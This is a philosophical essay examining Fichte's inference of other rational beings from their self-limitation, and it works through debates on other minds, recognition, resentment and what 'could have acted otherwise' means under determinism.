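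The alternative is to treat the other's freedom as a hypothesis and see whether her conduct confirms it. Supposing something in order to test it is not circular. In the 1840s, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune nearby. Fichte's provisional judgement, which becomes firm when the other responds, looks much like this kind of hypothesis.

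However, the student cannot tell from the clear half of the table that the woman could have used it, because a partition would have kept it clear whether or not she was free. He has to find this out another way, such as by looking for a partition or remembering that her papers covered the whole table when he came in.

These checks also keep the argument from being circular, because he can make them without assuming that she is rational. "Free" in step 1 could mean only that nothing prevented her from going further, which might also be true of a cat lying on the table. Or it could mean that she sets her own ends and acts on them, which the argument is supposed to establish. The argument can start with the weaker meaning and reach the stronger one through step 5, where the way she limits herself shows that she has a concept of the student's freedom. If "limited itself" means only that the cat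 stayed on its side when nothing held it there, the cat would satisfy the first four steps but not the fifth.

Treating freedom as a hypothesis is the better defence, although it turns Fichte's proof into an inference that can be mistaken. He may have had less reason to resist this change than his talk of certainty suggests. Nomer (2010), in *Fichte and the Relationship between Self-Positing and Rights*, points out that Fichte himself finds it unclear how to distinguish free actions in the sensible world from necessary ones in practice. If so, an observer needs evidence about the particular case.

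### The rational wrongdoer

The woman at the table could be a thief who watches the student for an hour, works out that he goes for coffee at eleven, and takes his laptop at five past. She has invaded his sphere, but the theft is at least as good evidence of reason as a nod would have been, because she had an end, chose a means to it and predicted what another person would do.

This is a counterexample to Fichte's claim that moderation of force is the only criterion of reason. He even says that I infer another person's rationality only from his having deliberately left a sphere open for me. Respect for my sphere may be enough for the inference, but it is not necessary.

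A defender of Fichte could reply that the thief also limited herself. She could have grabbed the laptop at half past ten, with the student sitting behind it, and she waited because she had a reason to. Most plans involve some restraint of this kind. But if waiting for the owner to leave counts as self-limitation, then self-limitation doesn't require respect for his sphere, and Fichte can't use it to derive mutual recognition. If Fichte insists that only respect for the owner's sphere counts, he has to accept that there are other signs of reason.

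In the theft case, too, the woman's taking the laptop is evidence of a plan only if she could have left it where it was. If someone had jolted the table and the laptop had slid into her open bag without her noticing, her leaving with it would not be evidence that she had planned anything.

Fichte discusses a person, C, who violates my sphere after having recognised me. If C robs me of my freedom, Fichte says, I must still attribute the act to C, because the voice and the gait are the same. I had thought of C's body and reason as belonging together, and this act forces me to separate them. I can still ascribe rationality to C, but only as something contingent. I may treat him as a "merely sensible being", that is, as one more physical thing, until his actions again show body and reason together.

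This permission is narrower than it sounds. Ramsauer (2023), in *Between Thinking and Acting*, quotes a later passage in which Fichte explains that having a right to coerce someone means only that the other person cannot use the law of right to prevent it. That person may still resist physically or appeal to the moral law.

Fichte still takes C to be rational. My complaint against C is that he has contradicted himself by treating me first as a rational being and then as an object. Fichte says that in making this complaint I set myself up as a judge over C, but also invite him to judge alongside me and demand that he find my response consistent. There would be no point in demanding this of a branch that fell on my car, since a branch can neither contradict itself nor agree with me. The complaint therefore presupposes that C can still follow an argument. His act has lost him a claim to be treated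 in a certain way, but it gives me no reason to doubt that he can think.

Several commentators suspect that Fichte confuses these two things. As Ramsauer reports, Frederick Neuhouser thinks that Fichte shifts between a descriptive and a normative sense of "rational individual", and Paul Franks makes a similar complaint about "recognizing someone as a person". The thief is rational in the descriptive sense, since she acts on a concept of her goal, but she doesn't treat others as the normative sense requires. *Fichte's Developmental View of Self-Consciousness* finds two conceptions of recognition in the *Foundations* that would separate these senses. Elementary recognition concerns a human being who can respond to reasons, so the thief would qualify for it even while stealing. Political recognition concerns an individual who respects the rights of others.

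Ramsauer proposes a different way to account for the thief. He suggests that, in Fichte's principle of right, I limit my freedom by judging which actions fall within my own sphere, even if I then act outside it. If I am about to tread on your toe and you push me away, your push counts as an action within your sphere. The thief can limit her freedom in this sense and still steal. She knows that the laptop belongs to the student, which is why she waits until he has gone. This explains how a wrongdoer can have the concept of right, but it cannot be the self-limitation from which Fichte infers reason. The student cannot observe a limit that the thief sets only in thought, and Fichte insists that others cannot know what I think.

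The charge of self-contradiction also doesn't apply to a thief who has never had anything to do with her victim. Ware, in *Fichte's Voluntarism*, distinguishes passively recognising someone, by seeing that he may be rational, from actively recognising him, by treating him as such. He argues that the first doesn't oblige anyone to do the second. Consistency requires people who have entered into community to continue respecting each other, but it doesn't give them a reason to enter. Fichte comes close to admitting this in a passage Ware quotes, where he says that there is no absolute reason why someone should adopt the principle of right. So a thief who understands that the student is rational and declines to treat him accordingly may be wicked without being inconsistent.

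Her failure to respect his sphere is therefore weak evidence that she lacks reason. Nomer notes that Fichte accepts that people do not always treat others as free and rational, even when they have reason to believe that they are. The details of a violation can also be strong evidence of a rational agent. If the student returns to find his laptop and its charger gone, he should suspect someone who means to use the laptop, whereas he might blame a draught or a clumsy elbow if he found it on the floor.

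## Whether other minds are inferred or recognised in practice

In his argument from self-limitation, Fichte treats another being's conduct as evidence that it is rational. Altman thinks this is the wrong way to look for other minds. He argues that no outward sign can establish that someone else is free, and that Fichte's ethics, unlike his theory of right, does not rely on such signs.

### Kant's outward signs

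According to Kant, I know people only as they appear to me, and everything that appears has a natural cause. So I cannot know that anyone is free, including myself. I may still believe in my own freedom because I feel that I ought to do certain things, which makes sense only if I can do them. But I don't feel other people's obligations. I only observe their behaviour, in which Kant finds "signs" or "marks" of reason.

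Altman discusses three interpreters who think these marks are enough. Patrick Frierson looks for signs of conceptual thought, above all language, because Kant holds that free actions have motives in the understanding and are not mere reactions to stimuli. H. Tristram Engelhardt compares persons with organisms. We make sense of a tree by treating its parts as if they had purposes, and of a woman who gives reasons for her decisions by treating her actions as expressions of an inner life. Engelhardt thinks this amounts to knowledge of other persons. Carol Van Kirk looks for signs of moral deliberation. She would say that when a man pockets a wallet he has found, hesitates and then hands it in, his behaviour is coherent only if we assume he is rational.

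Altman replies that a solipsist can accept that all these signs are present and still deny that there is a mind behind them. Behaviour can look like deliberation, and make sense as deliberation, when nobody is deliberating. He adds that if appearances could establish freedom, they would also establish my own freedom, and Kant would not have needed to appeal to my sense of obligation.

The first reply is too strict, because a sign doesn't have to entail what it indicates. A fever doesn't entail an infection, but it is a good reason to suspect one. The last reply works better against Engelhardt than against Frierson, who concedes that the marks cannot justify a belief in anyone's freedom. Frierson claims only that they are good enough for deciding whom to hold responsible, since they accompany higher faculties in my own case. He can still base the claim that I am free on my sense of obligation,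 and use the marks only to extend that claim to others. That is Mill's argument from analogy again, and it still generalises from one case. Altman objects that a practical commitment is not just a theoretical belief with lower standards of proof. He may be right, but a judge deciding whom to blame still needs some way to tell a responsible agent from a puppet.

Altman's argument is stronger when it concerns the kind of freedom Kant had in mind. If natural causes account for everything the man does with the wallet, that freedom has nothing left to explain in his behaviour. But his behaviour may still be evidence of reason in the more modest sense used here, since a man who can be moved by reasons is more likely to hand in a wallet than one who cannot understand that it belongs to somebody.

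### From duty to persons

On Altman's reading, Fichte argues in his *System of Ethics* (1798) that I feel a duty first and then conclude that other persons exist. Philosophers usually go in the opposite order, establishing that someone is a person before concluding that I have duties to her. On this account, I feel immediately that I should not go beyond certain points, and I explain these limits to myself by supposing that other free beings are there. Fichte notes a similar thought in the philosopher Schelling, who wrote: "I shudder and stop. I hear the warning: here is humanity!"

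In the *Foundations of Natural Right*, you learn that another being is rational when it stops, whereas here you learn it when you stop yourself. Suppose that you are now the one at the edge of a stranger's garden. The gate is open, but you feel that you shouldn't go in, and you take this as a sign that the garden belongs to someone. It must still be possible to act otherwise, but this condition now applies to you. If the gate were locked, you would have met an obstacle and not a duty, because "I should not go on" makes sense only if you could. But you can't learn what the owner is able to do from the fact that you could go on.

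The feeling may also have a source other than a free being. Many people feel that they ought not to smash an old doll or carve their initials in an ancient yew, though neither is a free being. Altman would answer that a moral feeling is not a proposition and needs no justification from the person who has it. But "there is a free being here" is a proposition that can be false. Fichte says that we *infer* freedom outside us from the feeling, so he has to rule out rival explanations, as Kant's traveller did.

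### What speaking to someone presupposes

The philosopher Stephen Darwall, in *History of Modern Ethics*, starts from one person addressing another. Someone who asks a friend to go to the shop, or a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups, is trying to give the hearer a reason and not simply to cause a movement. To do this, the speaker must regard the hearer as competent to consider reasons and be freely guided by them, and the hearer must regard the speaker as competent to give them. Darwall quotes Fichte's description of the hearer as a being that "may also not follow that requirement."

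Addressing someone therefore still presupposes the counterfactual condition, because one can summon only a being that may refuse. Asking a boulder to stay where it is would be pointless, since it will stay there anyway. Telling the paralysed stranger to move along would also be pointless, but she could explain why. Darwall's account allows for this difference because he finds two requests in every summons, a specific one to do something and a general one to listen and consider. The paralysed stranger can grant only the second. For a summons to make sense, she must be able to respond to what you say in more than one way, but she need not be able to walk away.

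Darwall also holds that anyone who hears the specific request has already granted the general one, and has thereby recognised the speaker's authority to ask for a hearing. That doesn't seem to follow. If a man in my railway carriage shouts at everyone to listen, I can't help hearing and understanding him, whatever I think of his authority, so my hearing him is not evidence that I recognise it. Taking off my headphones to listen would be better evidence.

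Presupposing that something can respond doesn't show that it can, since people also plead with cars that won't start. Ware objects that Darwall assumes we know the other's dignity and never asks how we come to see it. He points out that at first I don't know whether the other is rational, most obviously with infants, but also with adults who have not yet made themselves intelligible to me.

Infants also show that the presupposition has to be weaker than Darwall makes it. *Fichte's Developmental View of Self-Consciousness* takes the summons to be the upbringing through which a child becomes able to respond to reasons. A father who asks his six-month-old daughter which socks she would like speaks to her as if she could choose, though he doesn't suppose that she can. Years of being spoken to this way help her become able to choose.

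### Invitation or demand

Wood notes that Fichte's word for the summons can cover anything from begging to demanding. He leans towards "invitation", because Fichte stresses that the hearer may decline. The German philosopher Axel Honneth insists on that reading. Giladi (2023), in *Does contemporary recognition theory rest on a mistake?*, argues by elimination that the summons is a demand. He thinks an invitation is too weak, since a wedding invitation doesn't oblige anyone to attend, and that a plea leaves too much up to the hearer. When Oliver Twist begs for more food, the man in charge decides whether Oliver's needs count for anything.

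A demand such as "Get off my foot!" differs from a command, which people obey because of who gave it. The reason to get off my foot is that you are hurting me, and my saying so only reminds you of it. Giladi therefore rejects Darwall's view that the force of a summons comes from the speaker's authority. He thinks it comes from the hearer's responsibility for someone who can be hurt.

The argument by elimination works only if its list is complete, and the list has no place for "your turn", said to a card player whose mind has wandered. Still, the choice between an invitation and a demand affects the counterfactual condition. The hearer is free to refuse either, but a demand also presupposes that the hearer can comply. If you decline my invitation, I needn't ask whether you could have come. But if you are standing on my foot and stay there after I tell you to move, I will resent it unless you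 couldn't move.

### Resentment and excuses

Resentment is the central example in the philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and other responses to the good or ill will that people show us. He thinks being open to these attitudes is part of having relationships with people, so we don't adopt them because an argument has convinced us that other people are persons.

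Some pleas, such as "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative", remove my resentment of a particular injury. Philosophers now call these excuses. I still regard the man as someone I could resent on another occasion. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", concern the agent himself and are now called exemptions. These incline me to what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which I see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. I can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but I can only pretend to reason with him.

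Suppose you fall off a ladder in your garden and the stranger outside doesn't come to help. When you learn that the gate was locked, you stop resenting her, but you don't conclude that she has no mind. The locked gate is an excuse, which means that her failure to help was not evidence of her will. An exemption would mean that she lacks some of the capacities that make a person someone to reason with. Strawson thus arrives at the distinction between showing reason and having it by looking at how people treat one another.

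He also argued that a general belief in determinism, the view that causes fix everything we do, would not and should not make us give up the reactive attitudes. We are too deeply committed to them. Determinism also doesn't imply that everyone is deranged, or that everyone who hurts us was pushed. We take the objective attitude towards someone who is seriously deranged because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because we think his behaviour has causes.

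De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, describes how Strawson later gave up part of this argument. The philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected that determinism might make resentment inappropriate even if none of the usual pleas were true. Strawson could exclude this only by assuming that his list of pleas was complete, which was the point in dispute. In 1995 he accepted the objection and conceded that we rightly judge an action only if the agent "could have acted, and chosen to act, otherwise". He took this to mean that nothing overwhelming compelled the agent, who had the means and opportunity to do something else. Ideally, the agent knew what he was doing and was aware of other possibilities. Strawson thought all of this was compatible with every event having a cause.

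So the counterfactual condition returns in Strawson's work, although he seemed to need it least. De Mesel reconciles Strawson's earlier and later views by separating the question of why we have a concept of responsibility from the question of what makes someone responsible. The reactive attitudes help explain why we have the concept, but they are not among the conditions for being responsible. Similarly, caring about other people's good will could explain why we have the concept of a rational being, but we would still have to find out which beings it fits.

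### Attitude and acknowledgement

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that we normally hold any belief about other minds that could need evidence. As Säätelä explains in *Human Beings and Automatons*, Wittgenstein asks what information we would convey, and to whom, by saying that a friend isn't an automaton. He answers: "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." We show this attitude when we wince at a friend's injury or wait for his reply, and it comes before any opinion about whether he is in pain or pretending. Wittgenstein imagines learning in a physiology class that people are automata, and says that this would not affect his attitude.

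In ordinary life, we do seem to recognise other minds rather than infer them. We can see that the woman next door has a mind without checking whether her garden gate was locked, though we would need to check before deciding that she stopped there out of courtesy. Whether someone could have acted otherwise therefore still matters when we judge particular acts.

Wittgenstein also asks what a mistake in such an attitude would look like. In lectures, he imagined a tribe that regards its slaves as automata, although they speak the same language as their masters. When a slave screams in agony, the masters are no more horrified than if a ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä says the masters have no facts wrong, and he doubts that we can make full sense of the example. Yet he also says that a person's attitude doesn't make a fly alive. By the same reasoning, a slave's pain doesn't depend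 on his master's attitude, and a master who thinks the slave feels nothing is wrong. The master may also contradict his own view in practice. If he punishes slaves for disobeying, he already treats them as able to understand an order and refuse it.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell held that knowing about another person's pain is not enough. In a passage that Techio quotes in *Seeing Souls*, Cavell writes that "your suffering makes a claim upon me", and that I must do or reveal something in response. He calls this acknowledgement, and says that its alternative is avoidance of the other person rather than ignorance of him. He later explained, in a passage quoted in *Passing Judgment, Conceding Perfection*, that he meant acknowledging as an interpretation of knowing, not a substitute for it.

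Cavell compares failing to see a person's mind with failing to see the rabbit in a drawing that can also be a duck. I miss the rabbit because I am seeing a duck, not because the drawing hides it. He calls the corresponding failure with people "soul-blindness". Techio mentions the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, manufactured beings that meet every behavioural test for being human, and observes that one can still avoid treating them as human. Since I can withhold this acknowledgement, my giving it may reveal something about me, but whether I am right to give it depends on the replicant. Seeing a mind in a puppet is also a mistake, and I can't tell from the idea of acknowledgement which of the two mistakes I am making.

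### Which beings to address

If Altman is right, Fichte's qualms about the man who lent him a horse are how he knows that the man is a person. This is close to an answer Fichte had called unphilosophical, that he already knows how to distinguish persons from horses.

People also differ in whom they recognise as persons. Altman admits in a note that Fichte's appeal to conscience hides how much moral feeling depends on a person's surroundings. He also cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who uses "subperson" for someone whom others recognise as sharing their characteristics but not as a full person. If a slaveholder feels no duty to the people he owns, the practical view gives him no way to discover his mistake. He could discover it from the outward signs that Altman dismisses, since the people he owns argue, make plans and refuse orders.

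Feelings are an even worse guide to unfamiliar beings. One person may feel a duty to an octopus or a talking machine while another feels none, and each has the same grounds for trusting their own reaction. To settle the disagreement, they would have to look at what it does.

People can begin to recognise another mind by speaking to it. When a visitor to a cottage gives her name to a voice that might be a parrot's, she is already treating it as something that could give her one answer or another.

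## What "could have acted otherwise" means if the world is deterministic

When a stranger stops at your open garden gate, you assume she could have walked in. Determinism seems to make this false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines determinism as the view that the past and the laws of nature jointly determine everything about the present and the future. If it is true, the state of the world in 1600, together with the laws, already fixed that she would stop at your gate this afternoon. She seemingly could no more have walked in than if you had locked the gate. No action would be open to anyone except the one they took, so nobody would ever meet the counterfactual condition or show self-limitation.

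The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this worry into an argument. *When the Will is Free* sets out its steps, with "N" standing for "this is true, and nobody has a choice about it". Applied to the stranger, they are:

1. N(if the past was as it was, then if the laws hold, she stops). Determinism makes this a necessary truth, and nobody has a choice about those.
2. N(the past was as it was).
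3. So N(if the laws hold, she stops).
4. N(the laws hold).
5. So N(she stops).

Steps 3 and 5 rely on a rule called Beta. Under this rule, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p implies q, then nobody has a choice about q. Defenders of the argument think Beta is the only part anyone could reasonably dispute.

However, having a choice about stopping means one could have done something else, so the argument depends on what "could" means. Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" is always short for "can, in view of" something. I can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of my bank balance. Kratzer describes a professor who thinks it makes no sense for a judge to ask whether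 a murderer could have acted otherwise, because he couldn't have, given the whole situation, including all his dispositions. But the judge probably meant to hold only some aspects of the situation fixed, so the professor has answered a different question.

The counterfactual condition is about evidence, so it needs a sense of "could" in which an observer can have evidence that someone could have acted otherwise.

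### The same past and the same laws

In the unconditional sense, the stranger could have walked in only if she might have done so with the whole past and all the laws of nature exactly as they were. List quotes the philosopher Susan Hurley, who calls this the "outright possibility" of acting otherwise.

To observe it, you would have to return the world to its exact state just before she stopped, let it run again, and see whether she ever walked in. Nobody can do this. If she comes back tomorrow and walks in, the world is no longer in that state, if only because she remembers today. If sixty of a hundred strangers stop, small differences between them might explain which sixty, and if all hundred stop, each may still have had a slight, undetermined chance of going on. So whatever you record from the kitchen window is compatible with both determinism and its denial.

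Physics might show that the laws of nature are not deterministic. But as List points out, there is little agreement on whether quantum events make any difference at the scale of a human being, and if they do, they may contribute only randomness. On standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, a Geiger counter that clicked could have stayed silent given the same past and the same laws, but that is not evidence that it clicked for a reason.

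A defender of the unconditional sense can reply that a requirement may be genuine even if nobody can check whether it is met. That may be true of freedom and desert. Perhaps the stranger isn't free, or doesn't deserve thanks for her courtesy, unless it was outright possible for her to walk in. But if the counterfactual condition used "could" in this sense, you would never be entitled to infer reason from anyone's restraint, even at an open gate.

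Determinism doesn't weaken the evidence that an action gives about an agent's understanding. Even in a deterministic world, creatures that understand whose garden they are approaching might stop at an open gate more often than other creatures do, so stopping there would be evidence of understanding. Stopping at a locked gate would not be, because creatures would have to stop there whether or not they understood.

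### What she would have done if she had chosen

In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have" often means only "she would have, if she had chosen to". He observed that when a cat and a dog have both spent the afternoon on the ground, we still say that the cat could have climbed a tree and the dog could not. This difference between them is real even if everything has a cause. In its usual modern form, this conditional analysis says that someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

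In this sense, the stranger at the open gate could have acted otherwise, while the stranger at the locked gate could not. Determinism doesn't rule this out, because in the closest world where the first stranger tries to walk in, something else is slightly different too. You can also get evidence that she could have walked in by trying the gate yourself or by remembering that the postman came through it this morning.

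According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen objected that the conditional analysis is itself a premise, and that any argument that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise is also an argument against the analysis. This is a fair objection to someone who offers the analysis as proof that we are free. But an observer who only wants to know whether a lock explains why the agent stopped can use the conditional without claiming that it captures everything we mean by "could".

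The more damaging objection is that the agent may have been unable to choose. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to make that choice. Similarly, suppose the stranger has a pathological dread of snakes and your hosepipe is lying coiled on the lawn. She would get in if she tried, but she can't try. Her halt passes the conditional test, even though it is more like paralysis than courtesy.

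Moore suggested that saying we could have *chosen* differently might mean only that we would have done so if we had chosen to make that choice, for example by making an effort. But then someone can ask whether the stranger could have made the effort, and so on without end. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, tried to avoid this regress by leaving choice out of the "if" clause. On his version, she can walk in intentionally if having beliefs and desires that made walking in reasonable would lead her to do it. This doesn't help, because her dread prevents her from having the desire.

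List, adapting an argument from Lehrer, argues that "she can" and "she would if she tried" do not mean the same thing. Suppose that she does not try to enter, and that if she does not try, she cannot enter. Then she cannot enter. Yet both suppositions are consistent with it being true that she would enter if she tried.

The conditional sense of "could have acted otherwise" therefore lets an observer rule out physical constraints such as locks and paralysed legs, but not an inability to choose differently. An observer who knows only that the gate was open cannot tell whether dread or courtesy kept the agent from going through it.

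### Abilities as dispositions

The conditional analysis also goes wrong about a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, but she surely has the ability to make such putts. One way to allow for this is to treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the disposition. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have defended versions of this view. In Fara's version, someone has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. Determinism doesn't rule out such abilities, since a glass can be fragile in a deterministic world.

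Smith (2009), in *Rational Capacities*, discusses Gary Watson's case of a woman who has a drink that will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. If she is reckless, she doesn't think drinking is a mistake. If she is weak-willed, she thinks she shouldn't drink, and she could have resisted. If she is compulsive, she also thinks she shouldn't, but she couldn't have resisted. Smith says the weak-willed drinker has a rational capacity that she fails to exercise, while the compulsive drinker lacks it. He explains the capacity by how she would respond across a range of similar situations, not only by what she does in this one.

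An observer can find evidence of a disposition by watching the agent on other occasions. If the woman orders water whenever she has to drive home, that suggests she can resist. Smith's approach also handles the stranger's dread of snakes better. If she wouldn't cross the lawn even to pull a child out of the pond, she probably lacks the capacity to act on her reasons there.

The difficulty is that an agent may have a disposition it can't use. List mentions a pianist who generally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. Ann Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* distinguishes global abilities from local ones for this reason, and List quotes her view that global abilities don't give us the freedom that moral responsibility requires. Randolph Clarke similarly objects that if something would prevent me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then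 it isn't up to me whether I exercise my capacity.

The locked gate shows why this matters for evidence. The lock masks the stranger's general ability to walk into gardens without removing it, as the styrofoam masks the fragility of the glass. If "could" meant only having this disposition, she could have walked into the locked garden, and her stopping there would meet the counterfactual condition. So the condition requires what philosophers call a specific ability, which is the general ability plus the opportunity to use it. Vihvelin's account allows for this. Franklin, in *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, summarises it as the view that we have free will because we have a bundle of dispositions and are in surroundings without obstacles to using them.

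Even with that addition, a disposition to enter *when she tries* is of no use to someone who can't try. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that such accounts inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Dispositional accounts also make an observer rely on other occasions to judge this one. If the stranger has walked into your garden every day this week, you have good evidence that she can generally enter it, but today she may have a cramp.

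### One agent state, several physical states

List agrees with van Inwagen that "she could have walked in" states a possibility, not a conditional. But he thinks we should hold fixed the facts that appear in our best theory of human agency, not those of fundamental physics. Such a theory describes people by their beliefs, aims and abilities, and the large-scale features of their surroundings. List calls such a description an agential state.

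The exact physical state of the world fixes the agent state, but many physical states can realise the same agent state, just as many arrangements of air molecules can give a room the same temperature. List draws a diagram in which six physical states fall into two agent states and develop over five moments. A smaller model, with invented states, is enough for the stranger:

| Exact physical state | Agent state that it realises | The only thing that can follow |
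|---|---|---|
| p1 | A: gate open, wants the short cut, knows whose garden it is | she stops |
| p2 | A | she stops |
| p3 | A | she walks in |
| p4 | B: as A, but the gate is locked | she stops |
| p5 | B | she stops |
| p6 | C: as A, but with a pathological dread of what is on the lawn | she stops |
| p7 | C | she stops |

A history is a sequence of states. List calls a system deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some time are also the same from then on. The physical states in the table form a deterministic system, because each has exactly one future.

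The same seven histories are no longer deterministic if we describe them by their agent states. The histories that begin with p1 and p3 both begin with A, but in one she stops and in the other she walks in. List says an action is possible for an agent if she performs it in some possible agent history that matches her own so far. So she can either stop or walk in from A, but can only stop from B or C. The model allows two actions from A at the agent level although it is deterministic at the physical level, and it classifies both the locked gate and the dread correctly.

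The obvious objection is that the stranger is in one particular physical state. If it is p1, she will stop, and the fact that someone in p3 would walk in doesn't make her able to. If the three states that realise A are equally likely, the probability that she walks in is 1/3 given A, but 0 given A and p1. *On the foundations of the problem of free will* argues that List's solution does not satisfactorily allow the agent to do otherwise. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) uses assumptions to which he thinks List is committed to build a probabilistic model where physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

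List's defence in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, which he calls an indispensability argument, is that we should believe in whatever our best theories can't do without. We believe in electrons, for example, because physics needs them. Decision theory and game theory likewise need agents who have more than one option, and adding an option can change what these theories predict even if nobody takes it. The argument is persuasive about which concepts to use when explaining what people do, but less persuasive as an answer to someone who wants to know whether this stranger, in p1, had any real alternative.

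But the objection matters much less if you are observing her, because you will never know whether she is in p1 or p3. At best you will know that she is in A, and you can learn what is possible from A by watching people with similar beliefs and aims at similar gates. If some walk in and others stop, that is evidence that both actions are possible at the agent level. It isn't conclusive, because those who walked in may have been in more of a hurry, and so in a different agent state.

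The agent-level sense also has a drawback, because future research in psychology could show that people lack the ability to do otherwise. List accepts that they would lack it if their psychological states left only one action possible. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing usually explain only part of the variation in what people do.

List's sense of "could" also allows too much. If I draw a card from a face-down pack, drawing a red one may be possible given my agent state, but I can't do it on request. List mentions a stricter definition that David Storrs-Fox suggested to him, on which the action must be possible for the agent and she must also succeed if she tries. This combination of the agent-level and conditional senses suits the counterfactual condition better than either sense alone, because the conditional part rules out the cases of locks and lucky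 draws, and the agent-level part rules out the case of dread.

### "Could" as a label in a search

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) explains why people feel that several actions are open to them even if only one is physically possible. It starts with simple planning programs, which have a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. A program using forward chaining keeps a growing list of states it has found a way to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable" too. It treats its own basic actions as reachable before it searches, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

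The program then works out what would follow from each action and outputs the one whose consequences it ranks highest. Even if the program is completely deterministic, it has to make this comparison to find the only output it was ever going to give. Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain does something similar, and that "I could" is what the label "reachable" feels like from inside. He recommends saying "I could do it, if I wanted". In *Possibility and Could-ness*, a man who doesn't want to die could jump off a cliff, because jumping is among his actions, even though it is physically impossible that he will.

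When the stranger considers the short cut and rejects it because the garden is yours, the option she rejected is part of the explanation of what she did. One reader of the post objected that someone who knows no astronomy might say Mars could be anywhere in its orbit and, after learning some, say it could still be anywhere if it wanted to. This means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. But the stranger compares routes and takes the one she ranks highest, and Mars doesn't do this with orbits.

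The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a better objection in the comments, that we may never consider most of the things we could do. A very polite stranger may stop at the gate without ever thinking of walking in, but it would be odd to conclude that she couldn't have. Conversely, if she doesn't know that the gate is locked, she may label the garden reachable when it isn't.

Someone who can read a planning program can see which options it considered. With the stranger, you have to rely on indirect signs, such as a glance at the path across the lawn or a hand that moves towards the latch and then withdraws. These signs are evidence about her deliberation, not about the gate, which you still have to check. In Yudkowsky's sense, therefore, the options she considers open don't have to be open. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described similar cases, now well known, in which people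 decide for themselves although something they don't know about has ruled out the alternative.

### Settling what was open

Helen Steward denies that any of these weaker senses is enough. In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2014), she argues that determinism is incompatible with agency itself, not just with moral responsibility or free will. When a brick breaks a window, we trace the cause back beyond the brick to whoever threw it. When an animal acts, she thinks, earlier events may influence what it does, but the animal has to turn that influence into movement. In her terminology, the animal *settles* whether something will happen, and it can't do this if the past has already settled the matter. Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, notes that her claim covers making decisions, dancing and absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and that it applies to cows, spiders and perhaps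 earthworms.

Steward requires only that the particular action might not have occurred, which is weaker than the unconditional sense. She doesn't require that someone with excellent reasons to do one thing could have done another with the same reasons and the same past, and she accepts that a person's character may make the alternative inconceivable. It could even be inevitable that the stranger stops at your gate in some way, as long as this particular act of stopping wasn't inevitable. Steward also thinks random events among the stranger's atoms wouldn't be enough, because if the stranger's parts do everything and she only goes along with them, she isn't settling anything.

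Clarke objects that "settle" also has an ordinary sense that is compatible with determinism. A coin toss settles which team bats first, even if the laws of mechanics fixed how the coin would land. He asks why we should think that agency requires settling in Steward's stronger sense. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that her attempt to distinguish the two senses by time fails, since one can settle at noon, in the ordinary sense, what the past had settled long before. She answers that the structure of our concept of agency is an empirical question and appeals to developmental psychology. She suggests that as infants learn to make sense of how animals move, they come to think of an agent as something whose movements are not just the inevitable result of what came before.

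Even if Steward is right about infants, this is evidence about how people think of agents, not about whether anything fits that description. To check whether a cow settled where to put its foot, you would have to rerun the past, just as you would to check whether it could have acted otherwise in the unconditional sense. Steward finds it incredible that the early universe could have fixed every such step. But a cow that settles its steps would look the same as one whose steps were inevitable. If only the first is an agent, you can't tell by watching whether a cow is an agent, or whether the stranger is.

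## Rational agents who could not have acted otherwise

Some agents seem to act for a reason even though only one action is open to them. Such agents would be counterexamples to the claim that a rational being must be able to act otherwise. They might also show that an observer can infer rationality from an act that had no alternative. A possible example from Fichte's own theory is the summoner, whose call to act freely makes another being conscious of itself for the first time.

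### The compelled summoner

Fichte thinks I would never have become rational if nobody had summoned me. But my parents might have chosen not to summon me, and their parents might have chosen not to summon them. In *The Science of Rights*, an older English translation of the *Foundations of Natural Right*, Fichte objects that my rationality would then rest "upon chance", and that I would be a mere by-product of another person, who would be a by-product of a third. He thinks persons must be independent, so he concludes that the summoner had no choice. I compelled the summoner to treat me as rational before I could do anything, simply because he saw my body.

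Ikäheimo (2014), in *Autonomie und Normativität*, sets out the difficulty. If the summoner is free not to summon me, my rationality depends on chance. If the sight of a human body compels him to summon me, my rationality no longer depends on chance, but his summons is not a free self-limitation. Fichte needs the summons to be a free self-limitation, because he infers the summoner's rationality from it. In the same part of the book, he repeats that we have no ground for assuming that another being has limited itself unless it might have acted differently.

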